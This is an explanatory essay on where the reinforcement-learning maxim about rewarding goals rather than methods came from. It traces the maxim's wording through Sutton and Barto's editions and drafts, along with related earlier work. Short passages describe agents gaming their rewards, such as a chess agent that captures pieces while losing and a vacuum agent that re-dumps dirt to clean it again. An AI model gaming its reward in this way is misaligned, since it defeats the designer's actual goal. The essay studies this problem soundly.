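# Origins of the maxim that reward should say what to achieve, not how

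## What does the maxim say, and what is a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A well-known maxim holds that a designer should use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The wording is from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), which uses chess as an example. A designer should reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking the opponent's pieces or gaining control of the center. A program that earned reward for captures might find a way to take pieces even if doing so lost it the game.

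### The authors and their book

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto met through a research project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the late 1970s. The US Air Force had funded the project to assess the ideas of A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who thought single neurons might seek pleasure. Barto worked on it as a postdoctoral researcher. Sutton, who had corresponded with Klopf as an undergraduate at Stanford, joined as a graduate student and became Barto's first doctoral student. They published their textbook in 1998 and a second edition, about twice as long, in 2018.

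On 5 March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced that both men had received the 2024 Turing Award, which people often call the Nobel Prize of computing and which carries $1 million (University of Alberta, *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, 2025). ACM honored them "for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (*ACM Announces 2024 A.M. Turing Award Recipients*). Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta, and Barto is an emeritus professor at Amherst. In its news release, ACM described their textbook as "still the standard reference in the field" and said it had been cited more than 75,000 times.

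Few students of reinforcement learning are likely to miss the maxim. It appears in the book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which Sutton and Barto recommend in the preface even for broader courses that spend only a few weeks on the subject.

### Agent, environment and return

The maxim rests on definitions in the same chapter. The *agent* is the learner that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step of their interaction, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number.

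For a chess agent, the state is the position it faces and an action is a legal move. The opponent is part of the environment, so the next state is the position after the opponent replies. Sutton and Barto regard the natural rewards as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the game ends.

The reward comes from outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, because that computation defines the task. Designing a reward therefore means designing part of the agent's environment. The agent may know a good deal about how its rewards are computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve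 it.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives.

Many tasks consist of *episodes*, separate runs that each end before the agent starts again. A game of chess is an episode. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end.

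The agent's aim is to maximize not the next reward but the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come:

G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + ...

Here R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1, rewards far in the future also carry weight. In a task without end, the plain sum of rewards could grow to infinity, and a γ below 1 prevents this. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In tasks that end, γ can also be 1, which makes the return the plain sum.

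In chess with the natural rewards, nearly every term of the formula is zero. If the agent wins on its fortieth move, the first thirty-nine rewards are 0 and the fortieth is 1, so the return from the start of the game is γ³⁹. That equals 1 if γ is 1, and about 0.68 if γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.99, a win on the twentieth move would give about 0.83, so discounting makes a quick win worth more than a slow one.

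The rewards and γ together determine what the agent is trying to do, and a designer can get this wrong even in a very simple task. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot has to escape from a maze. Its designer gives it +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while finds that the robot is not getting any better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask whether the designer has effectively communicated the goal. The designer has not, because the formula gives a return of 1 whether the robot escapes after 10 steps or 10,000, so the robot gains nothing by hurrying. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze, which Sutton and Barto describe as a common choice, changes those two returns to −10 and −10,000.

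All this assumes what Sutton and Barto call the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since the same policy can lead to different results each time. If the hypothesis holds, a designer can state any goal as a reward. The maxim is advice about the separate problem of choosing a reward that actually states the intended goal.

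### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, reward and value are different quantities, and much of the maxim's meaning depends on the difference, though everyday speech hardly distinguishes them. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy, so value is a prediction of reward. A *value function* assigns a value to every state, and in practice the agent works with an estimate of this function.

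Suppose a chess agent is rewarded only for the result of the game, with γ = 1. In this invented example, it has reached a certain position in 100 games and gone on to win 50, draw 20 and lose 30. The average return is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is a reasonable estimate of the position's value. The agent can now win a rook. From the resulting position it has won 80 games out of 100, drawn 10 and lost 10, so that position's estimated value is 0.7. Winning the rook raises the expected return by 0.5, so an agent that chooses moves by value will take it, even though the reward for the capturing move is 0.

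So the agent can treat the rook as worth having without any reward for rooks. The worth comes entirely from the games it went on to win. A short equation shows how it travels back from the end of the game to the middle. The return from any moment equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the moment after, and it follows that

value of a state = expected next reward + γ × expected value of the next state.

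In this kind of chess, every reward before the last move is 0. With γ = 1, the value of a position is then the average value of the positions that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Those values depend in the same way on the positions after them, and so on up to the last move, which earns the +1 or −1.

Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of reward. But the agent chooses actions by value, seeking the states with the highest value rather than the highest immediate reward, because those states bring the most reward in the long run. Values are much harder to determine than rewards, since the environment provides rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values from experience and keep re-estimating them.

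The re-estimating matters for the maxim. If the agent begins to lose games in which it has won a rook, perhaps because a stronger opponent is offering rooks as bait, the average return from those positions falls, and so does the estimate. A reward for capturing rooks would stay the same, because the designer fixes it in advance and the agent collects it whatever happens in the rest of the game.

### Evaluation and instruction

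A reward is what Sutton and Barto call *evaluative* feedback, which indicates how good the chosen action was. They distinguish it from *instructive* feedback, which gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. A chess teacher who marks the best move in each position is giving instructive feedback. The result of a game is evaluative feedback, and it doesn't show whether some other move would have been better.

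Instructive feedback is the basis of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that someone has labeled with the right answer. Sutton read through Stanford's library on machine learning in the 1970s and found mostly supervised learning. In the Communications of the ACM article *A Rewarding Line of Work*, he said he knew from psychology that animals learn differently: "They do things to get rewards."

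Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, compares the source of the reward to a film critic. The critic may pan a film without knowing how to make a better one, and could in principle judge it without seeing it, by its effect on other people. Similarly, a reward can depend on the consequences of an agent's actions when nobody knows which actions would have been right, or even which actions the agent took. For example, a designer who cannot play chess well can still recognize checkmate. Barto considers the ability to give rewards without knowing the right actions a key strength of the method.

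Because a reward doesn't identify the correct action, the agent must search for it. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a single situation and ten possible actions. They drew each action's true average reward from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and added random noise of the same variance to every reward. One agent always took the action with the highest average reward so far. Over 1,000 steps, it leveled off at a reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. An agent that took a random action one time in ten did better in the long run. A learner with instructive feedback would not have needed to experiment, because it would have received the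 correct action after its first try.

The distinction between evaluation and instruction does not exactly match the maxim's distinction between "what" and "how". A reward for capturing pieces is evaluative, because the agent receives a number rather than a move, but it encodes the designer's belief that captures lead to wins. That belief is knowledge about how to reach the goal, and Sutton and Barto advise keeping such knowledge out of the reward signal.

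### Sparse reward and the two meanings of "shaping"

A reward that depends only on the final goal is often *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained agent may act for a very long time without receiving a reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto point out that this is partly due to the agent's policy, since an agent that acts more or less at random seldom gets to the rewarding states even if they are reachable. For example, a beginner at chess who moves at random against a competent opponent will almost never win.

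The word *shaping* refers to two different remedies that are easy to confuse. The older meaning comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak, and they waited a long time for a swipe to reward. They then decided to reward anything that looked remotely like a swipe, at first perhaps only a glance at the ball. After that, they rewarded only behavior that came progressively closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box.

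In *staged shaping*, the trainer starts with a reward the learner can already earn and changes it step by step toward the one that fits the real task. The trainer can also change the task. A chess agent might begin with positions one move from checkmate and work backward to the full game.

The other meaning of "shaping", common in later research, is a *supplementary reward*, given on top of the reward for the real goal for something the designer expects to help. For example, a designer might add a bonus for each captured piece to the +1 for winning. In their discussion of reward design, Sutton and Barto use "shaping" only for Skinner's procedure and call additions of this kind "supplemental rewards". They recommend staged shaping and warn against rewards for subgoals. By the last stage of staged shaping, the agent receives only the original reward. A bonus for captures stays in the sum G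 until the designer removes it, and the agent maximizes that total.

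## How was the maxim worded in 1998, and what changed by 2018?

Sutton and Barto give the advice in Section 3.2 of both editions, titled "Goals and Rewards", and the paragraph that contains it hardly changed between 1998 and 2018. Most of the changes are in the surrounding text. Sutton and Barto added the reward hypothesis, removed one of the maze rewards from the examples, cut the last two paragraphs and rewrote the footnotes. The short wording "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved" came later and is in neither the 1998 edition nor the first printing of the 2018 edition.

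Drafts of the second edition show when most of these changes were made. One has a copyright line of 2014 and 2015, another extends the line to 2016, and two more are dated January 1 and March 22, 2018.

### The passage in 1998

Sutton's University of Alberta website carried the text of the first edition in pages dated January 2005. In that edition, Sutton and Barto (1998) began the section by explaining that reinforcement learning expresses an agent's goal as a reward signal. They acknowledged that this might look limiting and responded with examples. A robot learning to walk can receive a reward at each step in proportion to its forward motion. A robot that collects empty soda cans can receive +1 for each can, and perhaps a negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. The other examples were a robot in a maze and a program that plays checkers or chess.

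Sutton and Barto reasoned that because the agent always learns to maximize its reward, people who want something from it must choose rewards that it can maximize only by achieving their goals as well. It is therefore critical, they wrote, that the rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished". As one application of this general rule, introduced with the words "In particular", they said that a designer should not use the reward signal to "impart to the agent prior knowledge" about how to do the task.

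The chess example came next, followed by the maxim. They described the reward signal as the designer's means of telling a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". The word "robot" is a little odd here, because the agent in the sentences just before it is a chess player. The robots appear in the previous paragraph's examples.

### What stayed the same

The chess example went through every draft and into the second edition with one correction. In 1998 Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding "subgoals such taking its opponent's pieces". The draft of 2014–15 still lacked the "as" after "such", but they had added it by 2016. The example kept the same two subgoals (taking pieces and controlling the center) and the same natural rewards for winning, losing and drawing.

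They also kept the reason, which is that an agent rewarded for subgoals "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal", for instance by taking pieces while losing the game. Both editions say "might" and use the example to illustrate a possibility. Neither cites a chess program that had behaved this way or reports an experiment in which one did.

### How the reward hypothesis entered the book

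In 1998 Sutton and Barto described the agent's aim only informally, as maximizing the total reward it receives in the long run. Their 2014–15 draft keeps this description but adds the reward hypothesis after it, set apart from the text and worded as in the published second edition. In the preface to that edition they date the start of work on it to 2012, though in the 2016 and 2018 drafts they had dated it to 2013. They therefore probably added the hypothesis to the book between 2012 and 2015, although the idea itself may well be older.

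In the second edition, the section's opening discussion ends with the claim that rewards can express any goal. The section then gives examples of rewards for walking, escaping mazes, collecting cans and playing chess, followed by the advice about choosing rewards.

In the first edition, Sutton and Barto claimed only that expressing goals as rewards "might at first appear limiting" but had proved flexible and widely applicable. They kept this sentence, slightly reworded, after they added the stronger hypothesis. They also kept an exercise in which students consider whether the framework can usefully represent every goal-directed learning task and try to think of clear exceptions.

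The advice appeared in the book well over a decade before the hypothesis did. The 1998 argument for it depended only on the observation that an agent maximizes whatever reward it gets. A reader who doubts that every goal can be expressed as a reward can therefore still accept the advice for the goals that can be.

### The maze reward that disappeared

The 2014–15 draft also has a shorter maze example. In 1998, Sutton and Barto described two common ways to reward a robot for escaping a maze. It could get nothing until it escaped and then +1, or it could get −1 for every step it spent inside. The draft includes only the −1 per step.

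Sutton and Barto did not explain the cut, but the +1 reward fit poorly with their own exercise about a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and shows no improvement. In the first edition, the exercise came at the end of the next section, so a student could read that the +1 reward was common practice and soon afterward have to work out why it had failed.

The robot in the exercise fails to improve because its designer uses no discounting, not because the reward itself is wrong. With γ at 0.9, escaping on the tenth step gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and escaping on the twentieth gives about 0.14, so the robot gets a higher return by escaping sooner. Both rewards are also consistent with the maxim, since neither contains information about the route.

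### The two paragraphs that closed the section

In the 1998 version of the section, two more paragraphs followed the maxim. They discussed a point that Sutton and Barto said sometimes surprised newcomers, which is that the environment computes the reward, not the agent, even though the reward defines the goal of learning. Animals seem to be different, because they recognize food, hunger, pain and pleasure through sensors inside their own bodies.

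Sutton and Barto replied that the boundary of the agent need not be the boundary of its body. If a robot's goal concerns its energy reserves, those reserves are part of the environment. If the goal concerns the position of its limbs, the boundary runs between the limbs and the systems that control them. They drew the line at the limit of the agent's control, because an agent should not be able to "simply decree" that it has received its reward. They added that an agent may still define internal rewards for itself, and that many reinforcement learning methods do this.

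Both paragraphs are still in Sutton and Barto's 2016 draft but not in their January 2018 draft. Most of the reasoning remains in Section 3.1 of the second edition, which also places the computation of reward outside the agent.

The remark about internal rewards, however, has no counterpart in Section 3.1. The 1998 edition warned against rewarding subgoals but soon added that an agent might set up rewards of its own, which left room for intermediate rewards that are not part of the designer's statement of the goal. Section 3.2 of the second edition gives the warning without this qualification.

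The cut also made the maxim more prominent. It had ended a paragraph in the middle of the section, and it became the section's last sentence.

### The footnotes

In both editions, Sutton and Barto add a footnote to the sentence about prior knowledge, suggesting other places for the designer to put it. In 1998 they wrote that the better places were "the initial policy or value function, or in influences on these", and cited Lin (1992), Maclin and Shavlik (1994) and Clouse (1996).

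Between the 2016 draft and the January 2018 draft, Sutton and Barto removed all three references. They also added a second "initial", so that the footnote read "the initial policy or initial value function". This removed an ambiguity, since the 1998 wording could also have meant the value function at any stage of learning. They had not yet removed the words "or in influences on these".

The draft of January 2018 has a second footnote, attached to the maxim. It refers readers to Section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", where Sutton and Barto discuss the difficulties of following the advice. This section was new. The contents lists of the first edition and the 2014–15 draft show no section with such a title, and the last chapter of the 2016 draft has only one section, on another subject. The maxim had therefore been published at least eighteen years before Sutton and Barto added a section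 on designing rewards.

Sutton and Barto made no further changes to Section 3.2 before publication. The wording is the same in the January draft, the March 2018 draft and the first printing.

### The wording after the first printing

Copies of Sutton and Barto's second edition differ in their wording. One copy still describes the reward signal as a way of communicating "to the robot what you want it to achieve", exactly as in 1998. The row of numbers on its copyright page runs from 10 down to 1, which identifies it as a first printing, since publishers usually remove the lowest number each time they reprint a book.

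An undated copy of the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has the same page numbers but a different last sentence, in which the reward signal conveys to the agent, instead of the robot, "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The footnote on prior knowledge is also shorter. It mentions the initial policy and the initial value function but omits the words about influences.

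The undated copy is almost certainly the later of the two. It includes two exercises on value functions that are in the first printing but not in the March 2018 draft, so it is unlikely to be older than that draft. It also corrects an error in the first printing. In a pole-balancing example, the agent receives −1 when the pole falls, and K is the number of steps before this happens. All four drafts and the first printing relate the return to −γᴷ. In the undated copy the exponent is K − 1, which agrees with Sutton and Barto's rule for discounting a reward K steps away.

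The undated copy may come from a later printing or from a corrected electronic file. In the preface to the March 2018 draft, Sutton and Barto invited corrections to the historical notes for "the electronic version of the book", so they expected to keep revising it. The undated copy also has a small new error in the paragraph on chess, "aining control" of the center.

The table compares the versions. The January and March 2018 drafts share a column with the first printing because they agree on every point listed.

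| Feature of Section 3.2 | 1998 | 2014–15 draft | 2016 draft | 2018 drafts and first printing | Undated later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hypothesis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +1 for escape among the maze examples | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Closing paragraphs on the source of reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works cited on where to put task knowledge | Three | Three | Three | None | None |
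| Footnote to Section 17.4 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "or in influences on these" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Addressee of the maxim | The robot | The robot | The robot | The robot | The agent |

The new last sentence means the same as the old one. "Agent" suits a chess program better than "robot", and it is the term Sutton and Barto use in the rest of the paragraph. Changing "what you want it to achieve" to "what you want achieved" makes the two halves of the sentence match.

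The shorter footnote could matter more. An initial policy or value function is a starting point, which the agent revises as it learns. "Influences on these" could also cover help that arrives during learning, such as a teacher's advice. Read literally, the later footnote leaves only the starting point. But the dropped words never fit the grammar of the original sentence, in which the places "are" the initial policy "or in influences", and Sutton and Barto may have cut them just to fix that.

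## Which earlier ideas does the maxim draw on?

Sutton and Barto name no source for the maxim, which appears in Section 3.2 of their book. In the preface to the first edition, they explained that most chapters end with notes crediting the sources of their ideas. The notes to the third chapter cover Section 3.1 and most of the sections from 3.3 on, but have no entry for Section 3.2. A footnote in that section cites works by Lin, Maclin and Shavlik, and Clouse, but these concern other ways to give an agent knowledge. The closest Sutton and Barto come to crediting a source is a general remark that Christopher Watkins's 1989 work influenced how they presented the reinforcement learning problem.

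They may have regarded the advice as their own, or as common sense that needed no credit. They may also have overlooked a source, since they apologized in the preface for having "undoubtedly left out some important prior work".

It is also unclear whether they had given the advice in print before 1998. They had published together since at least 1981, and any of those papers could contain an earlier version. One likely place is *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995), a chapter that introduces reinforcement learning to brain researchers. Barto begins by explaining what kind of feedback a learner needs and where it might come from, but he gives no advice there on choosing rewards. One chapter can't show that the advice was new in 1998, so the first edition is only the earliest confirmed source.

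The ideas behind the maxim are easier to trace than its wording.

### Judging results without knowing the right action

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect*, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. The animal can therefore learn the right response without being shown it.

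In the late 1970s, Barto and Sutton searched the early machine learning literature for work on learning by trial and error and were surprised by how little they found. Barto recalled in 2019 that many researchers had set out to study it but ended up studying error correction, which requires a known right answer. Farley and Clark simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network in 1954, but devoted their next paper entirely to classifying patterns. In 1960 Widrow and Hoff compared their learning method to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error, although the method worked by reducing the gap between the program's output and the correct one. In 1973 Widrow and two colleagues did study learning by trial and error. Their name for it was "learning with a critic", which set it apart from learning in which a teacher supplies the right answers.

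The critic became central to Barto's account. In 1995 he contrasted it with the error signal in supervised learning. The error signal shows the learner in which direction to change, and someone must derive it from a standard of correctness, which a critic need not have.

Sutton and Barto drew the same contrast in Section 2.4 of the 1998 edition, using a small experiment to show what happens when a learner treats evaluations as instructions. They credited the main argument and results to Sutton's 1984 work and cited further analysis by Barto from 1985, 1991 and 1992.

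The experiment has two actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. A learner might take a success as evidence that the action it took was correct, and a failure as evidence that the other action was. It could keep a tally and choose the action with more evidence. This works well when one action succeeds more than half the time and the other less than half.

Now suppose the two actions succeed 10% and 20% of the time. The better action still fails four times in five, and each failure counts as evidence for the worse one. On average, the better action's lead in the tally shrinks by 0.6 each time the learner takes it (0.8 − 0.2) and grows by 0.8 each time the learner takes the other (0.9 − 0.1). These effects cancel when the learner takes the better action about 57% of the time (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)), so the learner keeps switching between the two and never settles on one.

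With success rates of 80% and 90%, the learner can get stuck instead, because even the worse action nearly always seems correct. Averaging over 2,000 runs, Sutton and Barto found that the method chose the better action only slightly more than half the time. The learner has to compare an action's evaluation with those of other actions before it can conclude anything about which is best.

This line of thought explains why a designer can reward only the result, but not why the designer should. Barto acknowledged in 1995 that an evaluation is sometimes just the size of an error, and in 2019 that a reward may come from comparing the agent's action with a desired one. Such feedback is evaluative but still rewards how the agent acts, as a bonus for captures does. The maxim therefore also depends on the reason in Section 3.2, that the agent may collect the reward without achieving the goal.

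### The critic that learns

Barto's 1995 chapter also describes how an agent can get feedback during a long task without extra rewards from its designer. He divided the critic into two parts. The *fixed critic* supplies what he called primary reinforcement, which corresponds to reward. In an animal, evolution has built in the fixed critic's responses. The *adaptive critic* learns to predict future primary reinforcement, with later amounts counting for less, so its prediction is an estimate of value.

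The agent can then judge an action at once by how the prediction changes:

immediate evaluation = reward + γ × prediction after the action − prediction before it.

In the invented chess example, winning a rook raised the value of the position from 0.2 to 0.7. With γ = 1 and no reward for the capture, the evaluation is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move. If the rook is bait and the agent has learned that the resulting position is worth −0.3, the evaluation is −0.5.

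Barto described the benefit of a good adaptive critic using two terms from Paul Werbos, an early researcher in the field. A *tactical* objective concerns only immediate consequences, while a *strategic* one includes the long term. With such a critic, the part of the agent that chooses actions can learn tactically, from one evaluation at a time, and still serve the strategic objective. For Barto, reinforcement learning therefore included "learning to improve evaluative feedback" as well as learning from it.

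Sutton and Barto probably had this in mind in 1998 when they remarked that many methods let an agent define its own internal rewards.

### Samuel's checkers program

Sutton and Barto knew of Arthur Samuel's famous checkers program, which pursued pieces instead of wins. Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 701 in 1952, completed a version that learned in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in 1956. He described his learning methods in a 1959 paper. Sutton and Barto discuss his work in Section 11.2 of their first edition and Section 16.2 of the second.

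The program looked ahead from the current position and scored the positions it could reach. It then chose the best move on the assumption that the opponent would always try to make the score as low as possible. Each score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w0 × piece advantage + w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + ...

Piece advantage measured how many pieces the program had compared with its opponent. Kings counted for more, and Samuel refined the measure so that trading pieces was better when the program was winning than when it was losing.

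Samuel's program played many games against another version of itself and adjusted the weights during play, a method he called learning by generalization. It moved the score of each position toward the score it obtained by searching ahead from its next turn. Modern methods for learning values work similarly, and in 1995 Barto named Samuel's technique as a precursor of the adaptive critic.

But Samuel gave no reward for winning, and he didn't treat the final positions of games specially. Instead, he gave piece advantage a large weight, w0, that the program could not change. Sutton and Barto concluded that the program's goal was to improve its piece advantage, which they described as "highly correlated with winning" in checkers. Barto described the goal the same way in 2019.

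They also explained that the learning method could fail because it made the scores agree with one another, but nothing made them agree with the results of games. If the program gave every position a score of 5, looking ahead from any position would also produce a score of 5. The program would find no discrepancy to correct, even though its scores would be useless for choosing a move.

Samuel recognized this problem and hoped that the fixed weight would discourage such solutions. Sutton and Barto pointed out that the program could still reach them by setting the other weights to cancel the fixed one. For example, if the fixed weight were 10 and some combination of the other features matched piece advantage, the program could learn a weight of −10 for that combination, and the two terms would add up to zero in every position.

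Samuel reported that the program sometimes got worse during long periods of play against itself. To get it improving again, he reset the largest weight to zero. He thought the program had become stuck at a point where small changes to the weights no longer helped. Sutton and Barto suggested that its scores may instead have become consistent but had little to do with winning or losing.

The program was still a success for its time. Fairly good amateurs called this version "tricky but beatable". It developed a good middle game but stayed weak in the opening and the endgame.

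In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto describe a program with the opposite arrangement, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed in the early 1990s. It learned backgammon with a reward of zero at every step except a winning one, so its value function estimated the probability of winning. After about 300,000 games against itself, the first version played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs. One of these was Tesauro's Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and won the World Backgammon Olympiad in 1989.

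TD-Gammon is good evidence that a reward for winning can be enough. It does not show that Samuel's fixed weight held his program back, because the two programs played different games and Tesauro had a neural network and far more computing power.

#### Was Samuel the model for the chess example?

Several things suggest that he was. The first subgoal Sutton and Barto mention is taking the opponent's pieces, and they describe improving piece advantage as the goal of Samuel's program. One paragraph before the warning, they mention checkers alongside chess when they list the natural rewards for games. They had also known his program well for years before they published the book.

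However, they don't mention Samuel in Section 3.2, and they describe a different failure there. Their imagined chess agent becomes good at taking pieces but still loses. In Samuel's program, the danger they saw was that its scores might stop reflecting anything about the game, including the piece count. Samuel had also put piece advantage in the formula that estimated the worth of positions, and it acted as a goal only because the program had no reward.

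The example could just as easily have come from chess. Sutton and Barto credit Claude Shannon with proposing in 1950 that a chess program should score positions by their long-term advantages and disadvantages, and they thought Samuel's work had drawn on his suggestions. Chess beginners also learn early to win pieces and control the center. Sutton and Barto's interests suggest that Samuel's program was probably one of the cases they had in mind, but they don't say so.

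### Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give very similar advice in their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They apply it to the *performance measure*, the standard by which an outside observer judges an agent's success. Their advice covers more than rewards because it also applies to agents that don't learn.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum-cleaning agent. An obvious way to measure its performance is by the amount of dirt it cleans up, but a footnote in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) warned that a clever agent could bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is.

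In the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig moved the warning into the main text and changed the trick, so that the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. If a room contains one kilogram of dirt, an agent that collects it once scores 1, while an agent that collects it ten times scores 10 and leaves the floor no cleaner. They recommended rewarding a clean floor instead, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. They then stated the general rule that designers should base the measure on what they actually want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave.

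The example therefore came three years before Sutton and Barto's first edition, and the general rule five years after it. In their 1998 preface, Sutton and Barto thanked Russell for discussions and comments on drafts, and they recommended the 1995 textbook to readers who wanted to know more about search. Influence could have run in either direction, but none of this shows that either pair of authors took the idea from the other.

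The two rules also differ slightly. Russell and Norvig contrast results in the environment with the agent's behavior. A captured chess piece is a result in the environment, so their rule excludes a reward for captures only through the word "actually", because the designer doesn't want the pieces for their own sake. Sutton and Barto address this case more directly by saying not to reward subgoals.

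### Matarić's case for rewarding progress

Other researchers in the 1990s were deliberately putting task knowledge into rewards. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), the roboticist Maja Matarić argued that a single reward for reaching the goal suited real robots poorly because their sensors are noisy, they often have several goals at once, and they interfere with one another. She proposed that designers use what they know about a task to reward the robot more often.

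Matarić tested this on a group of four mobile robots that had to find small pucks and carry them to a home area. She gave the robots ready-made behaviors, such as wandering safely and heading home, and they had to learn which behavior to use in which conditions. The conditions included whether a robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home and whether another robot was near.

Matarić compared three kinds of reward:

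- a reward only for delivering a puck to the home area
- rewards and penalties for several events, including a reward for picking up a puck and a penalty for dropping one away from home
- the same event rewards plus *progress estimators*, which gave feedback while a behavior was under way, for example on whether a robot carrying a puck was getting closer to home

The robots learned least with the delivery reward alone. They did better with the event rewards and best when Matarić added the progress estimators.

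The delivery reward best fits the maxim, and its poor result illustrates the problem of sparse reward. A robot received no reward until it had found a puck, picked it up and brought it home.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence against the maxim. The robots with the delivery reward used Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, while the others used a simpler method that added up the rewards for each pairing of condition and behavior. The learning method may therefore explain some of the difference. Matarić also scored the robots by how much of a desired policy they had learned. That measure favors rewards built from the designer's knowledge of how to do the task.

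Picking up a puck is a subgoal, like taking a chess piece, and rewarding it creates a similar loophole. A robot could pick up a puck, drop it and pick it up again without ever delivering one. Matarić penalized dropping a puck away from home, so the robot gains nothing by this if the penalty is at least as large as the reward for picking one up. The ready-made behaviors also left the robots few ways to exploit the rewards. A chess program has far more freedom, and its designer would find it much harder to anticipate every way it could win pieces but lose the game.

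Sutton and Barto also used frequent rewards in some of their own examples, such as the walking robot. In another example from 1998, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places correctly, and they suggest a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. Smoothness concerns how the arm moves, but an owner might want it for its own sake, perhaps to protect the machinery, which would make it part of the goal. Matarić's reward for approaching home is harder to defend in this way, because being closer to home matters only if the robot then delivers the puck.

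## What is the argument, and does the chess example support it?

Sutton and Barto make their case in a few sentences of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Written out as steps, it looks like this:

1. The designer can state the goal as a reward.
2. The agent learns to maximize its reward.
3. An agent can reach a rewarded subgoal without reaching the goal.
4. Therefore, the designer should reward only the goal.

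The chess example illustrates only step 3, which can be tested with simple arithmetic. Researchers have disputed steps 1 and 2 at length, and the first three steps are not enough to establish step 4.

### Can the designer state every goal as a reward?

The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing expected cumulative reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first chooses a task and then looks for a reward that will get Bob to do it. She can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions Bob might go through.

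Alice has to use a *Markov* reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depends only on the latest step. Abel and colleagues proved that for each of the three ways to describe a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid. Its state is its position, and four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. No Markov reward makes these four better than every other policy, because the reward for a step to the left can't depend on whether the previous step was also to the left.

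A smaller task, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, pressing a red or a blue button in each, and should press a different color in each room. Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue in the first room, and c for red and d for blue in the second. Per round trip, the two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, while the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

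The designer can solve this problem by adding the last button pressed to the agent's state and rewarding a change of color. The limit therefore applies to a reward combined with a particular description of the state.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every case some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. But the designer needs to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

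These results matter less for the maxim than they might seem to, because many of the tasks describe behavior. "Always move in the same direction" specifies how the agent should move, not what it should achieve. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argued that defining goals this way leaves little role for intelligence, since the agent only has to carry out a policy that the goal already contains.

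They started instead from preferences over histories, meaning the sequences of observations and actions that an agent might experience, and over gambles between histories. They then proved that a Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
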